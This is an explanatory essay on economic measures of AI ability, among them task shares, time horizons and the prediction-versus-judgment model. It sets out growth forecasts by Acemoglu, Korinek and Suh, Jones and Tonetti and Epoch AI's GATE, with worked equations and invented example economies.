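# Economic Measures of AI Ability: Task Shares, Time Horizons and Extrapolation

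## What economists need from a measure of machine ability

Economic forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how output, wages and employment will change as machines take on work that people now do. Each forecast makes claims about which work machines will be able to do, and by when, and about how firms and workers will respond. For the first claim, economists need a measure of ability that rises as AI improves and can be used in an economic model. They have not settled on one. Some use the share of work tasks that AI can perform, some use the length of task it can complete, and some start from a theory of how an agent extrapolates from what it has seen to a new problem.

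Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham tabulated fourteen, published between March 2023 and September 2025. In the lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year.

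Part of that gap is plainly a disagreement about what AI can do. Acemoglu has AI affecting 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh have it performing all of them within twenty. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also puts AI's abilities first among the points on which Acemoglu and Korinek differ. But Acemoglu gets 4.6 per cent by multiplying 20 per cent, the share of tasks exposed to AI (those it could perform or speed up), by 23 per cent, the fraction of those that firms could profitably automate. The first factor describes AI and the second describes costs, so a critic who calls the product too low might be objecting to either.

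Similar figures can also mislead by measuring different things. In Cunningham's summaries, the Penn Wharton Budget Model treats 40 per cent of labour income as exposed to AI and estimates that AI adds 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, gives world growth of 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks. Penn Wharton's 40 per cent is income that AI might affect, while GATE's is tasks that AI has already automated. Without a common scale, economists can't tell how much of the gap between the two growth figures is a disagreement about economics.

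Cunningham's own view was that forecasters differ about the AI and largely agree on the economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested that view and came out against it. They asked 69 economists, among others, to forecast American growth under three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one it handles almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. Writing $Y$ for growth and $S$ for the scenario, they split the variance of the pooled forecasts in the standard way:

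$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid S)]}_{\text{within scenarios}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S])}_{\text{between scenarios}}$$

They then split each term into the doubt forecasters expressed about their own answers and the disagreement among them. For growth to 2030, disagreement about what happens within a given scenario made up 16.1 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur made up 0.3 per cent. The rest came from forecasters' doubt about their own answers.

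This lopsided result depends on which economists answered. The published variances imply that their average growth forecast was only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, so disagreement about which scenario will happen cannot change the forecast much. The analysis also capped growth at 10 per cent a year, well below Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent. Cunningham compared published forecasts that included the extremes, so both findings may hold for the people they describe.

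The result also depends on the scenario descriptions. If two economists picture different machines when they answer for "rapid" progress, the method counts any resulting difference in their answers as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues concede that this can happen and that it would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in thinking work and slower progress in robotics. That is fair evidence, though those respondents could still have done so by very different amounts.

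### Too ambiguous or too narrow

In September 2025 Cunningham observed that AI ability had no standard definition. He found the existing proposals either too ambiguous, such as "most economically valuable labor", or too narrow, such as a score on one benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a marking scheme). A month later, in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), he added that most academic forecasts assume no growth in ability and project only the effects of existing systems. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, whose working paper ProMarket summarised, also attribute differences between forecasts partly to a fixation on what AI can do at present. Forecasting the effects of better systems is hard without a unit for stating how much better they would be.

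The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 contains a well-known phrase that is similarly ambiguous. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reproduces this wording. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or pay. "Economically valuable" is also unclear, because the value of work changes once machines do it. Most people in England once worked on farms, and machines now do most of what they did, yet nobody would say that farm machinery does most of the valuable work in England today.

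*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI against set criteria, gives the charter only partial marks. The charter names a comparison, the human worker in an occupation, but leaves open the quality, supervision, cost and time. The paper accepts that a definition based on labour substitution captures what society cares about. But it objects that economic value is not a cognitive property, so the definition combines a claim about ability with a claim about the economics of deployment, two claims that a forecaster is trying to keep separate.

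Some definitions of AGI use only economic outcomes and leave out ability. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world output to grow by 10 per cent a year. Under the second, the forecast that AGI will bring fast growth is true by definition.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a score that combines ten cognitive domains, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27 per cent and its GPT-5, two years later, 57 per cent. The score is broader than any one benchmark, but the thirty-point gain does not show how many more work tasks GPT-5 can do, or what those tasks are worth. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) treats this mismatch between benchmarks and economic tasks as a central reason why AI's economic impact remains unclear even as its test results improve.

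### Reduced form and structure

A *task* is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform and that has a recognisable result, such as a drafted letter or a completed tax return. A *production function* is an equation that relates inputs to output. The simplest version is $Y=F(K,L)$, where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (such as machines and buildings) and $L$ is labour. Many economists who study automation add tasks as an intermediate step, so that labour and capital perform tasks and the tasks combine into output. AI ability can enter the equation in two broad ways.

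A *reduced-form measure* is a number that summarises how well AI performs but not why. The *task share* is the fraction of tasks AI can perform, measured by number of tasks, hours or pay. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The *expenditure horizon*, which METR proposed in July 2026, is the largest budget at which an AI still matches or beats a person given the same budget.

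A *structural model* derives performance from assumptions about what an agent knows and how it reasons. One family of models treats AI as a cheap source of predictions, or as a stock of knowledge that workers can draw on. Another treats AI as extrapolating from past cases to answer a question that is not among them. A third separates how much relevant information an agent has from how many reasoning steps, each depending on earlier ones, it can apply to that information.

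Reduced-form measures require fewer assumptions, and researchers can start collecting them immediately. In *The Curve*, Cunningham called the time horizon probably the best concrete metric available. He also argued that data alone would not be enough, because ability and adoption are both changing fast and a researcher who projects a trend without an explicit theory is relying on an implicit one. He compared relying on data alone to gathering COVID samples without studying how epidemics spread. His *Metrics of Agent Ability*, which METR published in July 2026, still compares several measures without settling on one.

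### Four tests for a measure

An economist can ask four questions about any of these proposed measures. Is it well defined, so that two people who apply it to the same system mean the same thing? Can anyone measure it? Does it predict performance on new tasks? Does it connect to output and wages?

A proposed threshold can be fairly well defined but hard to measure. One common in forecasting is that AI could feasibly automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not firms adopt it. This specifies a baseline year and a percentage, but *Definitional alignment* calls the measurement behind this family of definitions "enormous and contested", and expresses doubt that anyone can establish feasibility without deployment.

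Prediction is difficult because AI performance is uneven. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, observes that a system can be excellent on one request and confidently wrong on another that differs only slightly in wording or context. Users care about reliability on the task at hand, and an average over many tasks is a poor guide to that. The averages can be quite predictable, however. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) estimated scores on GDPval, a test made of real work tasks, from a few underlying factors in models' other benchmark results. For models left out of the fitting, the estimates accounted for 88 per cent of the variation ($R^2=0.88$), although some models landed well off the line, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell below it. But economists usually want to predict how a known model will perform on a new task, and an $R^2$ for new models on a known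 set of tasks gives no direct evidence on that.

On output and wages, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of a colleague who knows the firm, the tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score.

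Adding up performance on isolated tasks may overstate what AI contributes to output, even if the task results are right. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which people have different strengths and weaknesses while copies of an AI share the same ones. In this model, a well-sorted human team can beat a more competent AI because its members cover for one another. The paper also describes current AI as fairly poor at coordinating, and gives this as a reason why large gains in ability have come with little economic transformation.

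### An economy with four tasks

A small invented economy makes the differences between the measures easier to see. It has four kinds of task, and its AI can do two of them.

| Task | Time a person needs | Documentation | Share of all pay | Can the AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a standard letter | 15 minutes | good | 30% | yes |
| B: a common tax return | 2 hours | good | 30% | yes |
| C: a fix to a firm's undocumented software | 2 hours | none | 20% | no |
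| D: a month-long project | 160 hours | poor | 20% | no |

The AI's task share is 50 per cent by count and 60 per cent by pay. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, is near two hours. It succeeds at fifteen minutes, completes one of two tasks at two hours, and fails at 160 hours.

If the AI could do C instead of B, it would still manage one of the two-hour tasks, so the horizon and the share by count would not change. But the share by pay would fall from 60 to 50 per cent, a difference of a tenth of the economy's wage bill that the horizon does not capture.

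A share of tasks "by count" can count either kinds of task or every occasion on which a task is done. The 50 per cent figure counts kinds. To count occasions, suppose that every hour of work earns the same pay. The pay shares then imply that for each month-long project people write 960 letters, prepare 120 tax returns and make 80 software fixes. Counted this way, the original AI performs 93 per cent of tasks. It therefore does most of the work by occasions and by pay, but only half by kinds of task.

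None of these figures explains why the AI can do B but not C, which takes a person just as long. The documentation column suggests that the reason is how well each task is documented, and a structural model would try to use this to predict results on other tasks. A fifth task might be a well-documented audit that takes a person ten hours. A two-hour horizon implies that the AI will probably fail, while a model in which success depends on documentation predicts that it will succeed. The original four results cannot show which prediction is right, because the only task longer than two hours is also poorly documented.

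## Models of ability as a share of tasks

Economists who measure AI by its task share can put that number straight into a production function. Joseph Zeira built an early version in 1998, in a model of automation since the Industrial Revolution. Output in the model is the product of many task quantities, each raised to a power that reflects the task's importance. People perform a task until someone automates it, and after that a unit of capital does what a unit of labour did. If $a$ is the combined weight of the automated tasks and $A$ the general level of technology, then, up to a constant,

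$$Y=A\,K^{a}L^{1-a}$$

When $A$ grows at rate $g$, output per worker grows in the long run at $g/(1-a)$, because some of the extra output becomes extra machines. If $g$ is 1 per cent a year, automation that raises $a$ from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5 to 2 per cent.

But American growth and the share of income going to capital were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, while machines took over more and more work, as Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had offered one explanation in 2016: researchers also invent new tasks for people, perhaps as fast as they automate old ones, so the automated fraction need not rise. Aghion and colleagues instead kept the list of tasks fixed and changed how tasks combine. In their model, unlike in Zeira's, even a large quantity of one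 task can't make up for a shortage of another.

### How output depends on the share

Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and let $y(i)$ be the quantity of task $i$ that the economy performs. Output is

$$Y=\left[\int_0^1 y(i)^{r}\,di\right]^{1/r}$$

The number $r$ describes how well tasks substitute for one another. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-r)$, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio in which they use two tasks when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. At $r=1$ the tasks are interchangeable, and as $r$ approaches 0 the formula becomes Zeira's. When $r$ is negative the tasks are complements, so doing more of one adds little to output if another is scarce.

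Suppose machines perform a share $b$ of the tasks, counting every task equally, and people perform the rest. Capital spread evenly gives each automated task $K/b$, and labour spread evenly gives each remaining task $L/(1-b)$. Putting these quantities into the formula gives

$$Y=\left[b\left(\tfrac{K}{b}\right)^{r}+(1-b)\left(\tfrac{L}{1-b}\right)^{r}\right]^{1/r}=\left[b^{1-r}K^{r}+(1-b)^{1-r}L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

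With $r=-1$, an elasticity of one half, this simplifies to

$$Y=\frac{1}{\dfrac{b^{2}}{K}+\dfrac{(1-b)^{2}}{L}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{L}{(1-b)^{2}}\quad\text{as }K\to\infty$$

An economy with no automation produces $L$. With unlimited machines, it produces $4L$ if they can do half the tasks and $100L$ if they can do nine tenths. The factor $1/(1-b)$ appears twice because automation has two effects. First, workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, so at $b=0.9$ each remaining task gets ten times as much labour. Second, at $r=-1$ output is a harmonic mean of the task quantities, so a task done in unlimited quantity no longer limits output. Only a tenth of the tasks still do, which raises output by another factor of ten.

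The remaining tasks are therefore *bottlenecks*, or weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a homely case: computers invert matrices very fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Once machines are plentiful, making them better at what they already do adds almost nothing to output. Growth then has to come from a higher $b$, or from people getting better at what is left. For other values of $r$ below zero the ceiling is $L/(1-b)^{1-1/r}$, which gives these multiples of $L$:

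| Elasticity of substitution | $r$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.9$ | $b=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 16 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Two economists who agree that AI will perform 90 per cent of tasks can thus disagree several hundredfold about what that makes possible. Automating the last few tasks also raises the ceiling far more than automating the first few. At an elasticity of one half, automating the first half of all tasks raises the ceiling fourfold, while going from 90 to 99 per cent raises it a hundredfold.

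Output stays far below these ceilings with any realistic stock of machines. At $b=0.9$ and $r=-1$, an economy with ten units of capital per worker produces about $11L$, and it would need 81 units per worker to reach $50L$, half the ceiling. The ceilings also depend on displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks. If those workers stay idle, the ceiling loses one of its two factors of $1/(1-b)$ and falls from $100L$ to $10L$.

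Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the version without reallocation and find strikingly small gains from AI. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. If AI performed all the tasks that software now performs, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of one half. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of output, would add 50 per cent at that elasticity and less than 20 per cent at 0.3. These estimates cover only the first impact, and the gains would be larger over a longer period as some of the displaced workers moved to other work.

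The elasticity matters a great deal, and the evidence on it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, the average in one survey of the literature, while two other studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates all measure substitution between capital and labour, which includes firms switching a task from people to machines. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, so the estimates give an upper limit. The history of computing also suggests a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

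The economist William Baumol described the general pattern in 1967, observing that sectors where productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Aghion and colleagues use this pattern to explain the stability that Zeira's model could not. In their model, growth is steady if machines take over a constant percentage of the *remaining* tasks each year. At $r=-1$, taking over 1 per cent of them a year gives growth of about 2 per cent. In their simulation, capital's share of income settles near one third even as people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

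### Acemoglu's forecast and a rival using the same formula

Acemoglu's forecast, circulated in 2024 and published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses only a small part of a task model. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in an activity raises total productivity by the saving times that activity's share of the economy. For small changes the result does not depend on the elasticity, so the forecast is a multiplication. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method for projecting AI's effect on productivity.

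Acemoglu took the share of gross domestic product (GDP) in tasks exposed to AI from a study that rated tasks one by one. The fraction of those that firms could profitably automate came from a study of computer vision. The labour saving is the average of two experiments, which found gains of 14 and 40 per cent, and labour's share of costs turns it into a total saving. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and replaced three of the four numbers:

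| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | |

In the published version of his paper, Acemoglu gives a slightly lower figure, at most 0.66 per cent over the decade, and argues that even this could be too high.

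Only the first row is a disagreement about what AI can do, and it accounts for a factor of three in the nearly tenfold difference. Even that factor partly reflects how the shares were measured. The 60 per cent comes from a study that rated human abilities rather than tasks and did not weight its result by GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would change little. Their second number is better supported. The 23 per cent is for computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a decade implies that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, as one estimate for recent years suggests, the fraction rises to about half within ten years. Taking the lowest and highest values that Aghion and Bunel found for every factor gives a range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

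Cunningham's complaint about forecasts that assume no growth in ability applies to both columns. Aghion and Bunel let AI become cheaper, but they keep the list of tasks it can help with the same for ten years. They expect the gain to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, as it would for any technology with fixed abilities. Such a forecast can be right about the systems of 2024 and still be of little use for predicting 2034. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, makes the broader complaint that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel also leave out one of these channels, the use of AI to produce new ideas, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

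Most later estimates are higher than Acemoglu's. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up projections for 65 American industries and finds productivity gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services.

### Letting the share rise

A model of improving AI needs a rule for how $b$ changes. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, line up all tasks in order of complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform the task. At any moment machines can do everything below a threshold $I$, and the threshold grows exponentially, as computing power has. If $\Phi(i)$ is the fraction of tasks with complexity up to $i$, then

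$$b=\Phi(I)$$

The outcome depends on the upper tail of $\Phi$. If complexity has no maximum and $\Phi(i)=1-i^{-\lambda}$, a Pareto distribution, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them. Korinek and Suh set that percentage at 1 and get growth of about 2 per cent a year, with wages rising at roughly the same rate. If complexity does have a maximum, perhaps because a human brain can do only a limited amount of computation, the threshold passes it on a definite date. They try dates 20 years and 5 years away, and in both cases wages rise a little, then collapse before the last task is automated. In a fourth scenario, which combines a burst of automation with a long tail of hard tasks, wages also collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year.

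Wages fall when automation outpaces investment. Each newly automated task spreads capital over more tasks and leaves fewer for workers. When $b$ reaches $K/(K+L)$, each automated task gets only as much capital as each remaining task gets labour. Labour is then no longer the scarce input, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values and a Pareto tail, wages grow at twice the rate of automation as long as machines take over no more than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Wage growth slows above that rate, and wages collapse above 18 per cent.

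Their best-known result is growth of 18 per cent a year after full automation. AI's ability determines when the economy reaches full automation, but the growth rate after that comes from ordinary assumptions about capital and saving. In the long run it is $(A-\rho-\delta)/\eta$, where $A$ is now the output from a unit of capital, $\rho$ is how heavily households discount the future, $\delta$ is depreciation and $\eta$ is households' reluctance to let consumption vary over time. The chosen values give $(0.5-0.04-0.1)/2=0.18$. If $A$ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 per cent. In a variant where production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stalls.

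In this model the threshold rises by itself, whereas in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) it depends on investment. The first part of GATE turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second part converts effective compute into automation. More compute for training and running AI raises both the share of tasks AI can perform and the number of "digital workers" available for each. The third part calculates output, some of which pays for more computing power, and the cycle repeats. Users can assume either that all displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the labour force for good. These are the two cases whose ceilings differ tenfold at $b=0.9$.

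GATE brings economists closer to something they can measure, because companies record their spending on chips. But both models also depend on how much computation it would take to automate the tasks in the tail. Nobody can observe this yet, because engineers can only count the operations a machine uses on tasks it already performs, and no machine can do those in the tail. GATE lets users change the requirement for full automation. Epoch AI also added an option in which investors start out unsure how computing power translates into automation and learn as results come in.

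### Measuring the share since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure past values of $b$. They asked an AI research tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list tasks that had been essential in each sector throughout the period and that people could in principle perform. They had it judge how far each task was automated in each decade, and took a simple average. By this measure, machines performed about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In recent decades, machines have taken over a little under 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

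In their model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then.

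Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. In their own checks, halving the rate of automation reported by the AI tool reduces the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Models also differ on the share of tasks already automated. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61 per cent of tasks automated, a figure they chose so that the model reproduces labour's share of income. That leaves people with 39 per cent of tasks, compared with 19 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's model. Under the $L/(1-b)^2$ formula, this difference in starting shares alone produces a fourfold difference in the ceiling on output.

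In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines go on improving as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti also consider three versions of the tail, in which machines eventually do everything, can never do 3 per cent of tasks, or approach full automation without reaching it. In the slower forecast, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so growth statistics from that period could not reveal the shape of the tail.

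Critics mostly dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a later version whose fastest case reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040, predicts at least 30 per cent by then. The blogger argues that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago, too recently to show in data that end between 2017 and 2023, and expects robots to match typical workers at general labour by around 2030. After that, human labour would no longer be the weak link and the elasticity would hardly matter. The blogger attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when such robots arrive, and thinks the same model would give the faster growth with an earlier date. The dispute is therefore about $b$, and the historical series can't settle it because the blogger expects the trend to break soon.

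### Trouble with the list of tasks

A share of tasks depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose people still do one task out of ten, so that at $r=-1$ output can reach $100L$. If that task is instead listed as two, as teaching might be split into lecturing and marking, people do two tasks out of eleven and the ceiling falls to about $30L$, although nothing in the economy has changed. A modeller can prevent this by giving each half only half the weight, but then needs a basis for the weights other than counting tasks. Jones and Tonetti weight all listed tasks equally, so their result depends on the list. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the result varies.

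Thresholds cause a similar problem. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's formula but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. If AI could automate 55, 55 and 10 per cent of the activities in three equally paid jobs, and all activities had equal weight, the exposed share would be 40 per cent by activity and 67 per cent by job.

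Korinek and Suh reply to this kind of objection by defining tasks as "atomistic", meaning small, unchanging pieces of mental work, much finer than the job descriptions that statisticians collect. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. At that level, they argue, even new jobs contain no new tasks. A prompt engineer defines a goal, writes a draft, reads the result and decides whether to try again, and people did all of those things before generative AI existed. In theory, this definition avoids the problem of how to divide up work, but nobody has a list of atomistic tasks, so the share cannot yet be measured.

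Jones and Tonetti instead treat new work as new procedures for old tasks, which their model counts as higher productivity. A farmer, for example, has always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They also point out that when tasks are complements, adding one could lower output, since it is one more thing that can hold production back. They looked at a version in which new goods bring new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. That may be true for growth, but a model of wages without new tasks omits the mechanism that Acemoglu and Restrepo thought had kept people in work. Epoch AI lists the fixed set of tasks among GATE's limitations.

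A share of 50 per cent also doesn't show which half of tasks machines can do, or which they will do next. The models do include rules about order. Korinek and Suh assume that the tasks needing the least computation are automated first. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. People evolved good eyesight and balance but no special gift for chess. These rules are plausible on average but weak for any particular task. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some work for several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and neither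 the share nor the rules about order can settle the disagreement.

The order may also depend on financial incentives. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model by Jones and Tonetti improve productivity equally across all tasks, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. If they succeeded, $b$ would rise fastest in the bottleneck tasks. Coey has not built that model and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than making them work.

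Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses three measures in response to the criticism that one number is not enough: the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In his model, a 1 per cent improvement in machines at their existing tasks speeds up research by 1 per cent multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. A laboratory that spends a fifth of its budget on machines would therefore do research about 2 per cent faster if those machines became 10 per cent better. The machines' share of spending can never exceed their share of tasks in the model, so a laboratory's accounts give a minimum for the task share without anyone having to list the tasks.

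In most of these models a machine either performs a task or leaves it to a person, which makes it hard to include partial help, although much AI use is of this kind. Aghion and colleagues mention an alternative in which every task uses both capital and labour, and automation raises the weight on capital. Jones and Tonetti let a task count as, say, 35 per cent automated when they measure $b$, but not in the production function itself. Acemoglu's formula includes help as a cost saving averaged over all the affected tasks. Coey argues that the all-or-nothing assumption could bias forecasts towards slow growth, since better machines might also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks. The effect could be large. For example, if machines do 90 per cent of tasks, $r$ is −1, and AI makes people twice as fast at everything else, the ceiling on output doubles from $100L$ to $200L$. That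 is as much as if machines had taken over another 3 per cent of all tasks, but the task share is still 90 per cent.

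## Models of AI as cheap prediction or as knowledge

A task share measures how much of the work AI can do, but not what AI contributes to that work. Economists have tried to describe that contribution with two families of structural model. In one, AI supplies predictions and people decide how to act on them. In the other, AI supplies knowledge, which firms can use to do routine work or to help people who get stuck.

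### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and argue that recent progress in AI is progress in prediction. One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent.

Some invented figures show how a better prediction changes the choice. The bank earns \$1 by approving a legitimate payment, loses \$99 by approving a fraud, and neither gains nor loses by refusing a fraud. Refusing an honest customer costs it $c$ dollars in goodwill. If $q$ is the probability of fraud, the bank should approve when

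$$(1-q)-99q>-c(1-q)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q<\frac{1+c}{100+c}$$

At $c=10$ the cut-off is 10 per cent. Without a machine, the bank approves every payment in a batch of which 5 per cent are fraudulent, and loses \$4.00 a payment on average. Suppose a machine picks out a fifth of the batch with a fraud risk of 21 per cent, leaving the rest at 1 per cent. The bank refuses the risky fifth and its average loss falls to \$1.58, so the prediction is worth \$2.42 a payment. At $c=0$ the cut-off is 1 per cent and the same prediction is worth nothing. The bank would refuse the whole batch without it and can do no better with it, because approving payments with a 1 per cent risk only breaks even.

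Knowing $c$ is part of what Agrawal and colleagues call *judgment*, which means knowing the payoff to each action in each state of the world. In their model someone has to spend time working out these payoffs, whereas textbook decision theory takes them as given.

The model has two states and two actions. The safe action always pays $S$. The risky action pays either $R$ or $r$, where $R>S>r$, and at first nobody knows which payoff goes with which state. In each state the chance of the good payoff is $v$. Take two equally likely states, with $R=10$, $S=6$, $r=0$ and $v=\tfrac12$. The expected payoffs are:

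| | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No judgment | $S=6$ | $S=6$ |
| Free judgment | $v^2R+(1-v^2)S=7$ | $vR+(1-v)S=8$ |

Prediction alone adds nothing, because the risky action still yields only 5 on average in whichever state the machine predicts. With judgment alone, people take the risky action only if it succeeds in both states. With both prediction and judgment, they take it whenever it succeeds in the state that is about to occur.

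In this example, the value of a perfect prediction depends on how quickly people can judge. If waiting for a judgment reduces a decision's value by more than a quarter, nobody judges and the prediction is worthless. As judgment gets faster, the prediction's value rises to about 1.17, then falls to 1 because people who judge quickly can work out both states in advance. Prediction and judgment are thus complements over most of the range and substitutes when judgment is fastest. The chapter concludes that they are generally complements if judgment is not too difficult, but this condition excludes only the slow end of the range.

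### Will judgment stay human?

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge. They justified this in 2019 by saying that no AI could yet infer a utility function "that resides with humans", except in rudimentary experiments in closed environments. In 2025 Agrawal still held that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs, according to the summary of his interview with Euchner, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

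The 2019 chapter itself, however, describes how judgment can move into machines. Driverless cars are possible because people have worked out in advance what a car should do in each situation, so nobody needs to exercise judgment once the car has recognised the situation. The chapter sorts situations into three groups. In common situations, people know the right action and can program it. In the rarest, nobody can predict the state of the world well enough to do better than a default, which a machine can also follow. People exercise judgment in the middle group. Better prediction enlarges this group and programming people's judgments shrinks it, but the chapter does not model the programming, so it does not establish which effect will be larger.

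People's past choices are also data. If an AI can use them to predict what someone would decide, the values are still human, but nobody has to be paid to apply them. Economists interested in wages care about that paid work.

Even if humans still make the judgments, different people may make them. A radiologist who reports that a mass is probably benign is making a prediction. Weighing the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against that of a missed cancer is judgment, and the patient's own physician may be better placed to do it. The model therefore allows the need for medical judgment to grow while the number of radiologists shrinks.

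Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, objects to the whole framing, arguing that economists keep fitting their theories to the AI of the day. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to what programmers could spell out as rules. Over the next decade, deep learning, which trains neural networks on examples, let machines do many tasks for which nobody had written rules. The idea of AI as a "prediction machine" fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019, which learned to label inputs correctly. Erdil thinks "generative AI" is the latest case, because the term encourages people to imagine the future as better chatbots and image generators.

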